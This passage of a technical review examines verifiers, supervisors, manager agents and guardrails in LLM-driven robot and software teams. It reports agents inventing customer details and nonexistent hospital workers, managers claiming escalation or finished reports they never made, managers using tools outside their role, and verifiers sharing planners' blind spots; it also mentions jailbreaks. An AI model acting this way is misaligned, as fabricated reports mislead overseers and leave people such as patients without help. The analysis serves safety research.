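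Descriptions of these systems can suggest more checking than the experiments tested. *ManiAgent* (2025) lists MALMM among systems with "mutual oversight among components", but the only contribution of MALMM's Supervisor that was tested is choosing which agent acts next. *FPC-VLA* (2025) also has a component called a Supervisor, which predicts failures and corrects the robot's movements. Its ablation is evidence about verification, so combining it with MALMM's would mix results for two different jobs.

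Newer models may need less of the routing MALMM provides, and whether a separate router still helps is an open question. Singh and colleagues ran their experiments in June 2024 and blamed many of the single agent's mistakes on long conversations, in which it forgot the goal or used undefined variables. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), one recent model locates objects, plans the task and places the objects, but passes the grasping to a trained controller. The software connecting the model to the robot still mattered more than the choice of model.

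### What the experiments did not count

MALMM's evaluation, like the benchmarks for COHERENT and RoCo, doesn't record damage done during a run. In the paper's main example of recovery, MALMM drops a block, detects the mistake and finishes the tower. The run counts as a success, just as it would if nothing had fallen.

The paper doesn't report how many collisions the Supervisor prevented. The collision-avoidance rules are in the Planner's prompt, and the fixed cycle uses the same Planner. RoCo's program checks can reject a plan before the arms move, but no component of MALMM is assigned to do this. The Supervisor could keep bad code from running by calling the Planner before the Executor, but Singh and colleagues don't report any unsafe actions it blocked this way. They also don't report false alarms, where the Supervisor sent work back although nothing was wrong.

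The Empty Container log contains one event that such a count might include. While the arm was picking up the first item, the second moved about four centimetres. None of the agents mentioned it, and the Coder used the new position when it reached for the second item. The contact did no harm in this run. The Executor's position reports already contain the data needed to compare how often this happens with and without a Supervisor.

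## When does a separate verifier help, and what does it cost?

In MALMM, the agent that writes the plan also judges whether its steps worked. Other systems use a separate verifier to catch mistakes the planner overlooks. Whether it catches them depends largely on what it checks and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the planner.

### Judging whether a subtask is finished

*LLaMAR* (Morrison Orozco, Navak and colleagues, 2024) splits a central planner into four modules, each a language model with its own role. Suppose two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, have to put the groceries in a kitchen fridge.

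1. The Planner lists subtasks for the objects the robots have seen, such as moving the tomato to the fridge.
2. The Actor chooses the next action for each robot. Alice might pick up the tomato while Bob goes to the lettuce.
3. The Corrector explains failed actions and suggests remedies. If Alice was too far from the tomato to grasp it, the Corrector suggests moving closer, but the Actor still makes the choice.
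4. The Verifier judges whether the latest actions have completed any subtask, and moves the completed ones to a separate list.

All four modules run at every step, and the Planner relies on the Verifier's list to work out what remains. If the Verifier wrongly marks the lettuce as delivered, the team may leave it on the counter. If it misses a real delivery, the robots may waste steps on finished work.

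In the paper's search-and-rescue tests, two robots together carry a person to a drop-off point in an area with spreading fires. The Verifier checks whether the person has arrived, whatever route the robots took. It doesn't judge whether an action is dangerous.

Morrison Orozco and colleagues tested different combinations of modules on MAP-THOR, their benchmark of 45 simulated household tasks. These runs used two robots and GPT-4V, an early model that accepts images.

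| Modules | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.33 |
| Planner, Actor and Verifier | 0.45 |
| Planner, Actor and Corrector, with privileged information from the simulator | 0.67 |
| All four, without the privileged information | 0.66 |

The paper concludes that removing any module makes the system less effective, but the table doesn't show this for the Verifier. The second row adds the Planner and the Verifier together, so either could account for the gain of 12 percentage points. The third row leaves the Verifier out but gives the Corrector information that the full system lacks. The table isolates only the Corrector, which raised success from 0.45 to 0.66.

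The last two rows suggest that the full system copes almost as well without the privileged information, which matters because no simulator can provide that information in a real home. However, the full system still received the success or failure of each action from the simulator. A physical robot may have to detect failures itself, such as when its gripper closes without grasping anything.

### Checking results on real robots

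He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation*, tested a verifier under those conditions with three kinds of physical robot. After each small operation, their Verification Agent compares before-and-after images to judge whether the operation worked. If a grasp slipped, the same robot tries again. If an object is out of a fixed arm's reach, the Verification Agent refers the problem to a Planning Agent, which can send a mobile robot to help.

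In the food preparation task, one robot pours water into a cup of instant noodles while a second puts food on a plate. A third then carries the plate to the first robot's table. The researchers ran this and five other tasks with and without the Verification Agent.

| Task | With Verification Agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Basket shelving (two robots) | 12 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Collaborative pouring (two robots) | 11 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
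| Food preparation (three robots) | 10 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Three tabletop tasks (one robot each) | 39 of 60 | 16 of 30 |
| All six tasks | 72 of 120 (60%) | 29 of 60 (48%) |

This is a cleaner test of a checking role than LLaMAR's because only one component changes. The overall difference is 12 percentage points, with an approximate 95% interval from −4 to 27. The Verification Agent probably helped, especially on long tasks where one unnoticed error ruins the later steps, but chance could explain the result. He and colleagues attributed nine of the 31 failures in the runs without the agent directly to its absence.

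Noticing a failure was often easier than recovering from it. In separate trials, people moved objects during the task or placed them out of reach. On basket shelving, the Verification Agent identified 90% of these failures, and the Planning Agent then always produced a workable new plan, but only 40% of the trials succeeded. In the undisturbed trials of the full system, 29 of 48 failures came from choosing the wrong point on an object to grip or aim for. A verifier can trigger another attempt, but that attempt depends on the same skills as the first.

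Retrying could not fix the occasional irrecoverable failures that He and colleagues list, such as arm collisions. A verifier that compares images after each operation can report a collision but can't prevent it.

### Checking paths before anything moves

A program verifier can look for collisions in advance, as RoCo's checks do. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one to coordinate robots whose language models plan separately and don't negotiate.

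Each robot's model proposes a list of places to visit, and a conventional path planner turns the list into a trajectory, which gives the robot's position at every moment. If ξᵢ(t) is the position of robot i at time t, the verifier requires

‖ξᵢ(t) − ξⱼ(t)‖ ≥ d_min

for every pair of robots and every moment of the plan, where d_min is the smallest distance allowed between them. A team of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two robots need one comparison at each moment and ten robots need 45. That is little work for a computer.

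Suppose two cars have routes that each make sense alone but would bring both cars to the same junction after 12 seconds. The verifier predicts the conflict and sends one car's model the identity of the other car, where and when they would meet, and how close they would get. That model might then change the order in which its car visits its targets, while the other car keeps its plan. The process repeats until the verifier finds no conflicts.

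Khatana and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two vehicles each had to visit two, five or nine targets in any order and return to the start, and a trial failed if they came within 7 metres of each other. A central planner, used for comparison, needed less time with few targets, but the gap narrowed as the number of targets grew.

The map's format also affected the central planner's routes. When the planner received raw coordinates, it sometimes found shorter routes but was more likely to choose invalid points, including some off the map. It produced valid routes more consistently when it received a list of which points connect to which.

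These experiments don't show how many collisions the verifier prevented, because the researchers didn't run the separate planners without it. The three main measures are planning time over all trials, and planning time and path length in successful trials. None is a success rate, although the paper reports that finishing without a collision became harder with more targets.

The second set of tests used Crazyflies, which are small quadrotors. Two of them avoided each other in simulation, but only one flew in the physical test, so the paper has no result for coordination between real robots. The physical drone strayed from its planned path because of tracking errors, uncertainty about its position and outside disturbances. If each drone can stray by up to e metres, their planned paths must stay at least d_min + 2e apart to guarantee a minimum distance of d_min between the drones. With a minimum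 distance of 0.5 metres and errors of up to 0.2 metres, the planned gap must be at least 0.9 metres.

### Asking a language model to look for hazards

Geometric checks can't detect every safety problem. A drone may have a clear path to a shop's checkout counter, but landing there is a bad idea if a robot arm is about to start working on it. Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025) use this kind of example in *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* to motivate SAFER, a system with a language model whose only job is to review plans for safety.

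The task planner drafts a plan for the team. The safety agent receives that plan with a set of safety rules and writes feedback, such as a check to add before a handover, which the task planner uses to revise the plan. The safety agent is therefore a model verifier whose advice takes effect only if the planner follows it.

Khan and colleagues tested SAFER on 40 tasks from the COHERENT benchmark. Another language model judged each plan against 15 risk criteria and counted the violations. With GPT-4o, the safety agent reduced the count by 47%. The paper also reports a 77.5% reduction, but that figure compares SAFER on DeepSeek-r1, a stronger reasoning model, to GPT-4o without SAFER, so it combines the effects of the safety agent and the better model.

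Even in the 47% result, plans averaged about 18 violations per task over about 15 steps. Either the revised plans still contained many hazards or the judge counted very minor problems. The paper doesn't compare the judge's counts with accidents or human assessments, so it doesn't establish whether fewer violations flagged by one model would mean less harm to people or robots. It reports only steps and violations, not success rates, so it is also unclear whether the safer-looking plans completed their tasks as often.

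### Why the verifier's mistakes should differ from the planner's

Suppose a planner makes a serious error in 10% of its plans. A verifier that misses 20% of those errors lets 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of all plans through with a fault. A verifier that shares the planner's blind spots might miss 70% of them, and 7% of plans would then be faulty and approved. In general,

share of plans that are faulty and approved = p × m

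where p is the planner's error rate and m is the chance that the verifier approves a plan given that it is faulty. The second number has to come from the errors this particular planner makes.

An ordinary test might not distinguish the two verifiers. If researchers planted unrelated errors in a set of plans, both might catch 80% of them, and the second would fail only on the planner's own mistakes. The identification rates that He and colleagues report come from staged disturbances, so they are weak evidence about whether the Verification Agent would notice a misconception it shared with the planner.

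False alarms matter too. If the better verifier also rejects 10% of good plans, out of 100 plans it will reject eight of the ten faulty ones and nine of the 90 good ones. More than half of its rejections will be mistaken, and each will require another round of planning.

Language models are likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when both were more accurate individually. Replacing both the planner and the verifier with stronger models may therefore reduce the planner's errors while making the remaining ones harder for the verifier to catch.

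Adding more verifiers doesn't fully solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. For these ten judges, it gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, which is also the value that Hossain and colleagues report. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

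Using a different type of judge may not prevent shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and the overlap remained when the researchers switched to each vendor's more expensive models. The researchers could not determine why, though similar training or ambiguous criteria might have contributed.

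None of these three studies tested robots, but their results are a warning for robot systems that use one model in several roles. LLaMAR's ablation, for example, used GPT-4V for both the Verifier and the modules whose work it assessed. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) also caution that a model may justify its own unsafe plan when asked to critique it. In the strongest result they cite for a model that criticises plans, the model found up to 90% of errors, but they rate that study at high risk of bias.

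A geometric check is likely to make different mistakes from a language model. It can't misread an instruction but, like RoCo's collision check, it misses any obstacle that isn't in its data. If the planner uses the same data, it can't account for the obstacle either, and the check won't catch a plan that hits it. To be truly independent of the planner, a check therefore needs separate information as well as a separate method.

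### When a verifier makes the plan worse

The calculation above assumes that a rejected plan does no harm. In practice, a rejection usually leads to a new plan, which may be worse. The clearest evidence comes from software agents. In *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added a verifier between a planner and an executor on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents choose and use software tools.

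The verifier checked whether the plan was complete, whether the executor could carry it out and whether its steps were in a workable order. It approved the plan unless it found a concrete defect, and could send the plan back at most twice. The researchers varied the planner and the verifier but always used MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor.

| Planner | No verifier | GLM-5.1 as verifier | GPT-5.4 as verifier |
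|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | 74.5% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 75.3% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 planned better than GLM-5.1. It raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points when it checked GLM-5.1's plans, but made no difference when it checked its own. GLM-5.1 improved its own plans a little, but lowered accuracy by 5.1 points when it checked GPT-5.4's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that adding a verifier as a third role is worth the overhead only when the verifier could plan better than the planner.

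That conclusion fits the table, but the table covers only four pairings of two models on one benchmark. It also doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 helped GLM-5.1 because it was a better planner, because it made different mistakes, or both. In a second test with other models, a verifier also raised accuracy on questions about financial documents, from 53.3% to 62.7%.

The gap is smaller between the best three-role team (83.8%) and the best two-role team (80.4%). The three-role team was also cheaper, because GPT-5.4 only reviewed a short plan instead of writing one. Adding a verifier therefore need not raise the total cost if it lets a cheaper model do the planning.

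The rule probably applies less to program verifiers. A collision checker can't plan a delivery, but it can reliably measure the distance between two predicted paths. Its value depends on whether fixed code can test for the danger. The ability to plan and the ability to judge are harder to separate in a model verifier that reviews a plan's general quality.

### The cost in tokens, and the effect on safe success

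In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that check each action before it runs. The tasks were simulated customer-service requests to an airline and a shop. In the baseline, one model chose an action and the system carried it out. In the full version, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier with the company's rules in its prompt. The verifier could reject an action up to three times, after which the system accepted the last proposal by default.

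Safe success, counted separately, means that the agent achieved the customer's goal without breaking a rule. The arrows below show the change from the baseline to the full version.

| Model and domain | All successes | Safe successes | Tokens compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
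| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The main drawback was extra computation, though some of it came from the planner that the full version also added. Safe success stayed below 5% and was no higher in the baseline, so checking added few safe successes, and there is no evidence in the table that it turned any into failures.

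This is surprising because the paper also reports that the verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of forbidden actions. Part of the explanation is that agents rarely found an acceptable alternative after a rejection. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent got stuck or ran out of turns. The default acceptance after three rejections explains very little, because only 28 episodes reached that limit.

The other problem was that agents invented information. In one baseline run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The simulated system accepted them, and the agent completed the task. An audit found invented identifiers or similar fabrications in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's episodes in the shop.

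The interception rate probably leaves out most of these cases. If an agent proposed ten forbidden actions per episode and the verifier had a 94.1% chance of stopping each, about 54% of episodes (0.941¹⁰) would stay clean. The actual share among GPT-OSS-20B's successful episodes in the shop was about 3%. Sah and colleagues recommend a program that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier tool result, which would check where the information came from, not just whether the action looks reasonable.

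Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding about safe success rests on this one study. They rate the finding's certainty "Very Low", their lowest grade, which means the true figures are likely to differ substantially. The study also used small models, with the same model in every role, and shared blind spots are most likely in that setup.

The survey reports better results from Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a permitted alternative instead of only blocking a forbidden action. With GPT-5, compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. This evidence also comes from software agents in closed domains with explicit rules. In a robot team, the permitted alternative would also have to be physically possible from wherever the robots have stopped.

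### What a delay means for a moving robot

Little usually changes while a software agent waits for a verifier, but a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 metres during a three-second model check. Two robots approaching each other, each moving at that speed, close 6 metres in that time, which is most of the 7-metre separation in the CARLA tests. If a fixed rule takes 5 milliseconds to run, a single robot travels only 5 millimetres.

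Delays in practice vary, and researchers seldom report them in a useful form. Of the six systems for checking agents' actions in Dantas and colleagues' comparison, only one has a reported time per check: it uses fixed rules and takes milliseconds. None of the studies in the survey reports how much checking delays the whole task.

Model calls also take time. LLaMAR queries four modules at every step. If each query took three seconds and the queries ran one after another, a 30-step task would include six minutes of waiting for answers. SAFER adds two calls per step, which Khan and colleagues describe as a minimal increase in time and cost.

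Model verifiers are therefore better suited to reviewing plans than to controlling motors. Having the robots stand still during the review delays the task but keeps them from travelling before the plan is checked. The approved plan may still be out of date, because a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can move more than 4 metres during a three-second review.

SAFER deals with this by letting the language model choose safety constraints in advance and leaving their enforcement to a fast controller. The safety agent might specify that Robot 1's arm must stay away from people. A parser turns this into a control barrier function, written h, which is zero or positive as long as the robot is safe. For a person at distance d, a simple choice is h = d − d_min. In the simplest version, the controller must satisfy

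ḣ + γh ≥ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h is changing and γ is a positive constant. From the commands that meet this condition, it selects the one closest to what the task requires. With a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and γ set to 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from a stationary person may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second. At 0.6 metres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second, and it reaches zero at the boundary.

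No language model takes part in this loop, so a slow reply can't delay the braking. The model's judgement still matters, because the controller can't enforce a constraint that the safety agent didn't list. The mathematical guarantee also depends on data about where the person is.

Khan and colleagues demonstrated the design with two robots that had to put a spray can in a box. As a person approached, the first robot's arm moved back, and the robots later completed the task. A motion-capture system tracked the person's helmet. The paper describes this one demonstration and doesn't compare it with a run without the safety agent.

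## Do manager agents notice and handle their robots' failures?

The manager agent in Bai and colleagues' simulated emergency department has an easier job than a verifier, which has to find faults itself. One of the manager's robots reports the fault, and the manager only has to respond. The first study appeared in June 2025. In August, *From MAS to MARS* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) added a second study with a different team structure and a second model.

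### The planted failure

The hospital has assigned healthcare worker 80 to a confused and distressed patient. The navigation, information and display robots do their tasks in that order, and the manager then writes a report on the outcomes, any recovery attempts and the lessons learned.

Each robot is an LLM agent with one tool, a function that returns prepared text in place of output from the robot's hardware and databases. The studies used no physical robots. The manager has no tools. It should delegate the first three tasks to the robots and write the report itself.

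The navigation tool returns worker 80's location, a route to the room, and a message that the worker is on an urgent call and hasn't answered. The robot should report this, and the manager should propose an alternative or escalate to a human supervisor. Whatever the manager does, the next task begins with the news that worker 90 has arrived instead. The experiment therefore tests whether the manager responds, but it doesn't test whether that response would have brought anyone to the patient.

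Each run could earn 17 points: five for each of the three delegated tasks (one per criterion), one for the final report, and one for handling the planted failure. A team could ignore the failure completely and still score 16 points, or 94%.

### What written instructions changed

The first study used GPT-4o and CrewAI, a software library for building teams of LLM agents. Bai and colleagues ran the team five times without a knowledge base and five times with one. This document sets out which robot may use which tool, what each role covers, what counts as success and what to do when a task fails. It explicitly covers the planted failure by requiring the manager to provide an alternative or escalate if the navigation robot reports an issue.

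| Criterion | Without knowledge base | With knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Manager delegates to the right robot | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Manager judges correctly whether the task succeeded | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Manager handles the reported failure | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Manager writes a full final report | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Only the right robot uses each tool | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Robot does its task and interprets the output | 0.40 | 0.73 |
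| Robot reports the result to the manager | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| All 17 points | 45.29% | 72.94% |

The improvement in the total score is unlikely to be luck. The worst run with the knowledge base scored 61.76%, and the best run without it scored 55.88%. If the knowledge base made no difference, the scores of two groups of five runs would fail to overlap about once in 126 experiments. The knowledge base also raised the cost of a run from about 8 to 15 US cents.

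The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The researchers wrote the document after watching the team fail in exploratory runs of the same scenario, so it would probably help less in a new one. The scoring also counts one mistake several times. In 11 of the 30 delegated tasks, the manager did all the work itself and so lost the points for delegation, tool use, interpretation and reporting. Those four criteria account for 20.5 of the 23.5 points the five runs gained in total, so most of the improvement came from the manager letting the robots do their own jobs more often.

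None of it came from handling the failure. In the log of one run with the knowledge base, the navigation robot reported that worker 80 was unavailable and that the task should go to the manager. The manager marked the task as failed, then repeated the location, the route and the robot's message, including the statement that somebody needed to escalate the problem to the manager. It did not suggest another worker or contact a person.

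This manager had noticed the failure, and the high scores for judging outcomes suggest that most other managers had too. But Bai and colleagues also describe cases in which the manager reported success after the navigation robot had reported failure.

Five runs are enough to rule out that a GPT-4o manager with these instructions handles failures reliably, but too few to show that it never handles one. A manager that handled failures 45% of the time would still miss all five in about one such experiment in 20.

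### Five failure modes

Bai and colleagues sorted the coordination failures into five types and counted how many of the ten runs contained each.

| Failure mode | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access violation | 10 of 10 | The manager uses the information robot's tool |
| No timely handling of a failure report | 10 of 10 | The manager repeats the report and stops |
| Confusion of roles in the hierarchy | 8 of 10 | The manager collects the worker's details itself, or tells the display robot to write the final report |
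| Departure from the prescribed workflow | 4 of 10 | The manager fetches the display data in advance, and the display robot then fetches it again |
| Skipped work or false claim of completion | 2 of 10 | The manager claims to be compiling the final report but writes nothing |

These counts combine the runs with and without the knowledge base. The August paper concludes that all five types persist even with the knowledge base, but according to the June paper, both empty reports came from runs without it. The evidence therefore supports that conclusion only for the first four types.

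The tool violations are partly a software problem. The manager's instructions in the document prohibited it from using the robots' tools, but CrewAI allowed the calls. A permission check in fixed code could block them whether or not the model follows its instructions. The scripted tools also hid the consequences, because they gave the manager the same route they would have given the navigation robot. In a real hospital, a manager that skipped the robot might not have a current location.

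In one run with the knowledge base, the manager wrote in its final report that the task had been escalated to a human supervisor, but no run earned any credit for issue handling, which includes escalation. Someone reading only that report would have believed that a person knew about the waiting patient.

### Forcing the manager to respond

For the second study, Bai and colleagues moved the team to AutoGen, a library that MALMM also uses. The new design used code to give the manager a turn after every task and required the manager to comment on the result, whereas MALMM lets a language model choose every speaker.

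The researchers' second change was to switch on an AutoGen option for the robots, so that each one interpreted a tool's output with another call to the language model instead of passing it on raw. Each robot then had to report success or failure and add an alert if anything had gone wrong. Under its prompt, the manager had to answer an alert with a new plan and escalate if the problem remained.

Over 20 runs with GPT-4o, the average score was 88.97%. Issue handling rose from zero to 90%, and scores on the other six criteria ranged from 86% to 95%.

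In two of the 20 runs, the manager delegated nothing and invented the whole workflow. The forced turn requires a robot to have done a task, so it can't prevent this. A simple program could detect it by checking the log for calls to the robots' tools. If both of these runs scored zero for issue handling, the manager earned full marks for issue handling in the other 18.

The manager earned full marks for promptly responding with an alternative or an escalation, even if the alternative could not work. The navigation tool had only one scripted output, so no new plan could make the robot find worker 80 or a replacement. Only a person could have solved the problem, and GPT-4o's manager escalated to a person in just five of the 20 runs.

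In one of the published logs, the manager wrote that the team needed immediate human intervention, but then ended the run with the keyword for finished work instead of the keyword for escalation. A hospital system that waited for the escalation keyword would not have alerted anyone.

### GPT-4o compared with o3

Bai and colleagues repeated the second study with o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. They read the logs of all 40 runs, grouped the behaviour into themes and counted how many runs each theme appeared in. Four of them settled the themes by discussion.

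| Behaviour | GPT-4o (20 runs) | o3 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed plans with conditions and time limits | 0 | 20 |
| Use of one robot to help with another's task | 1 | 10 |
| Refusal of a task outside the agent's role | 4 | 5 |
| Escalation to a person | 5 | 13 |
| Manager catches missing or badly formatted data | 0 | 11 |
| Required data missing from a robot's report | 0 | 11 |
| Robot ignores the manager's correction | 0 | 9 |
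| Departure from instructions in favour of the agent's own logic | 4 | 14 |
| Task repeated without a reason | 1 | 20 |
| Claims that the tool outputs do not support | 2 | 11 |

o3 planned in much more detail. After the failure report, one o3 manager told the navigation robot to search the corridor and nearby rooms for worker 80. It also told the display robot to put up an urgent request for any available nurse. GPT-4o's managers gave only general plans and often got stuck reflecting on the problem when they didn't escalate.

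The last behaviour in the table is the most dangerous. In one o3 run, the navigation tool returned its usual message that worker 80 was unavailable, but the robot's agent reported success with a substitute, worker 82, who appeared nowhere in the tool's output. It placed worker 82 outside a supply closet and gave a route to the patient. The manager accepted the report and marked the task successful. In another run, the robot invented a worker 81 and claimed that the charge nurse had assigned this person as a backup. In a hospital, both teams would have stopped looking for help while the patient was still alone.

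Forced reporting can't catch this kind of error, because the robot did report and the manager did respond. A robot asked to interpret its tool's output can also misinterpret it. The manager needed access to the tool's original message, or a program that compared the number in the robot's report with the number in that message. Sah and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for customer-service agents that invent postcodes.

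Some of o3's strengths are weaker than they appear from the counts. Its managers caught missing data in all 11 runs in which its robots left data out. GPT-4o's robots made only minor formatting mistakes, so its managers had no comparable errors to catch. The experiment therefore doesn't show which model is better at checking reports.

The escalation counts have a similar problem. A gap as large as 13 runs to five would arise by chance in only about one experiment in 40, so o3 probably does escalate more often in this setup. But o3 itself caused some of the problems it escalated. In one run, the information robot twice reported success without giving the worker's name, ID or specialty, and the manager called for a human. The scripted tool returns all three, so the human would have had to recover data the robot already had.

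The prompts may partly explain these missing details. The information robot's prompt required a status of success or failure and, if necessary, an alert. It didn't mention the name, ID or specialty, which were in the task description and the manager's request. The robot may have been following one instruction at the expense of another, though Bai and colleagues describe its behaviour as a refusal to coordinate.

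Refusals could also count in a model's favour. When an o3 manager asked the navigation robot to page worker 80 and contact the charge nurse, the robot replied that it could only guide people. The researchers treated this as good awareness of its role. But the robot's prompt listed communicating with staff as a function of its navigation system, so at least part of the request was arguably its job.

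### Is team structure the bottleneck?

Bai and colleagues conclude that team structure is the bottleneck because agents need both clear instructions and a structure that makes them act on those instructions. The paper's April 2026 revision, *Before Humans Join the Team* (Bai, Ding and colleagues, 2026), calls structure the primary bottleneck, ahead of contextual knowledge and model capability. The revision uses the same two models with 20 runs each, so this stronger claim doesn't come from tests of newer models.

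The evidence that something in the second design worked is strong. Issue handling went from zero in ten runs to 90% in 20, far too large a change to put down to chance. It is much less clear what caused it, because at least five things changed at once:

- the software library;
- the manager's guaranteed turn after each task;
- the robots' interpretation of their tool outputs;
- the wording of the prompts, including the new alerts;
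- access to the tools, which now belonged only to the robots' agents.

The last change could matter a lot. In the first study, the manager often ran the navigation tool itself, so it had no robot's report to respond to. In the second, it had no tool and had to rely on the robots. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the library may explain some of the difference but attribute most of it to the new communication structure. They could test this by keeping AutoGen, the prompts and the tools fixed and removing only the manager's guaranteed turn. With an effect this large, a few dozen runs would probably be enough.

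The claim about model capability has less support, because GPT-4o ran in both structures but o3 ran only in the improved one. If o3 could also have handled the failure in the original structure, a better model would have been an alternative to a better structure. Without testing o3 there, we can't rank the two explanations.

All the runs also used one scenario and one planted failure, which the navigation tool described in plain words. A robot with real sensors may not detect its own failure, and its manager can't respond if no report arrives. The scores measure whether the agents followed procedure, not how long the patient waited or whether the delay caused harm.

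### Are these failures specific to robots?

Similar failures occur in teams with no robots. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) covers LLM agents on software tasks such as fixing code and solving mathematics problems. Bai and colleagues describe MAST as drawing on more than 200 tasks and sorting 14 types of failure into three categories.

All five of the hospital team's failure modes fit these categories. Role confusion, tool violations and departures from the workflow are failures to follow the specification. Ignoring a robot's report is a case of misalignment between agents, which includes disregarding another agent's input. The empty final report is a failure of task verification, which includes stopping too early.

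This overlap is to be expected, because every robot in the simulation is a function that returns text. The study shows that a robot team's manager can have the same weaknesses as a software manager, but not which additional failures would appear with physical robots.

### What happens with newer models?

GPT-4o and o3 are old for late 2026. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in software environments where each agent serves a different user and all the users share a limited resource. They did not deliberately introduce a failure for a manager to handle, but some of their tests separate the effect of a leader from the effect of instructions or code.

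Their main comparison is between a team and a "coordinator", a single agent that receives every user's request and does all the work. The coordinator usually beat the teams, but it is more like a central planner than a supervisor. The team lead, an extra agent that directs the others and has no user of its own, is closer to a manager.

A lead helped most when the agents had to share an overnight budget for running jobs. Without a lead, the teams achieved 30% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 12% with Sonnet 5. Every version with a lead did better at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. But the lead was also told to get the most value from the whole budget, so the gain is the combined effect of the role and those instructions.

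Paliskara and colleagues tested the two separately in another environment. Four agents each had to fix a piece of code and get it through a shared testing machine before a deadline, and there wasn't enough time for all four. In the hardest scenario, the teams achieved 65% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5. Adding a lead without any written guidance reduced this to 38% for Opus 5 and 44% for Sonnet 5. Telling the agents which fixes mattered most, with no lead, raised Opus 5 to 97%. Sonnet 5 reached 95% when its agents were also told to drop the least important fix. The last two results come from only five runs each, but they suggest that the teams needed priorities more than a leader.

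In a third environment, agents placed group orders and bookings, and the researchers measured whether the result respected one user's particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in roughly half of the cases where an order went through, that agent acted before the message was in its context.

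The researchers reran the failed attempts with different remedies. The table shows how many then respected the request.

| Remedy | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a simple rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Code blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

This is better evidence for forced communication than the hospital study, because only the code changed. Giving one agent sole authority made almost no difference, but making sure it had the information before it acted made a large difference.

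The fourth environment, a simulated clinic, shows that written instructions can sometimes be enough without a lead. Each agent had to book an urgent patient into a full calendar and rebook whoever lost their place. Many agents instead offered a later date or a place on a waiting list. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. With both models, the instructed agents did better than the single coordinator.

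The GPT-4o manager also had written instructions for its emergency. In the logged run it repeated the robot's report, so it had clearly read it, but it did nothing about it. Newer models may be better at acting on such instructions, or the clinic's instructions may have been easier to follow. Running the hospital team's original CrewAI test with a 2026 model would help show which explanation is right.

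## What does a safety guardrail on a single robot check?

A guardrail checks what a robot is about to do, whereas the manager in the hospital study could respond only after a robot had failed. Most guardrails for robots run by language models check one robot at a time. Researchers test them with planted hazards and dangerous requests, so the results come closer to measuring harm avoided than the task scores in most team experiments do.

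### From a general rule to a checked plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard to deal with two problems. Language models make mistakes, and people can jailbreak them, which means writing prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse to do. RoboGuard works in four steps.

1. Before the robot starts work, people write general safety rules and a description of the functions the robot can execute.
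2. A language model reads these together with the robot's semantic map, which records the places and objects around it. The model turns the general rules into specific ones for this scene.
3. It writes the specific rules in temporal logic, a formal language that ordinary code can check.
4. Code compares the robot's proposed plan with the rules and intervenes if the plan breaks one.

The model that writes the rules is separate from the planner and never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak that works on the planner cannot directly change the rules.

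### One rule and three plans

RoboGuard uses linear temporal logic, which treats a plan as a sequence of steps. It adds a few operators about time to the usual "and", "or" and "not":

- G p means that p holds at every step;
- F p means that p holds at some step, now or later;
- p U q means that p holds until q does.

Suppose a general rule tells the robot to stay out of blocked areas, and the map of an office marks the east corridor as blocked. The specific rule is then

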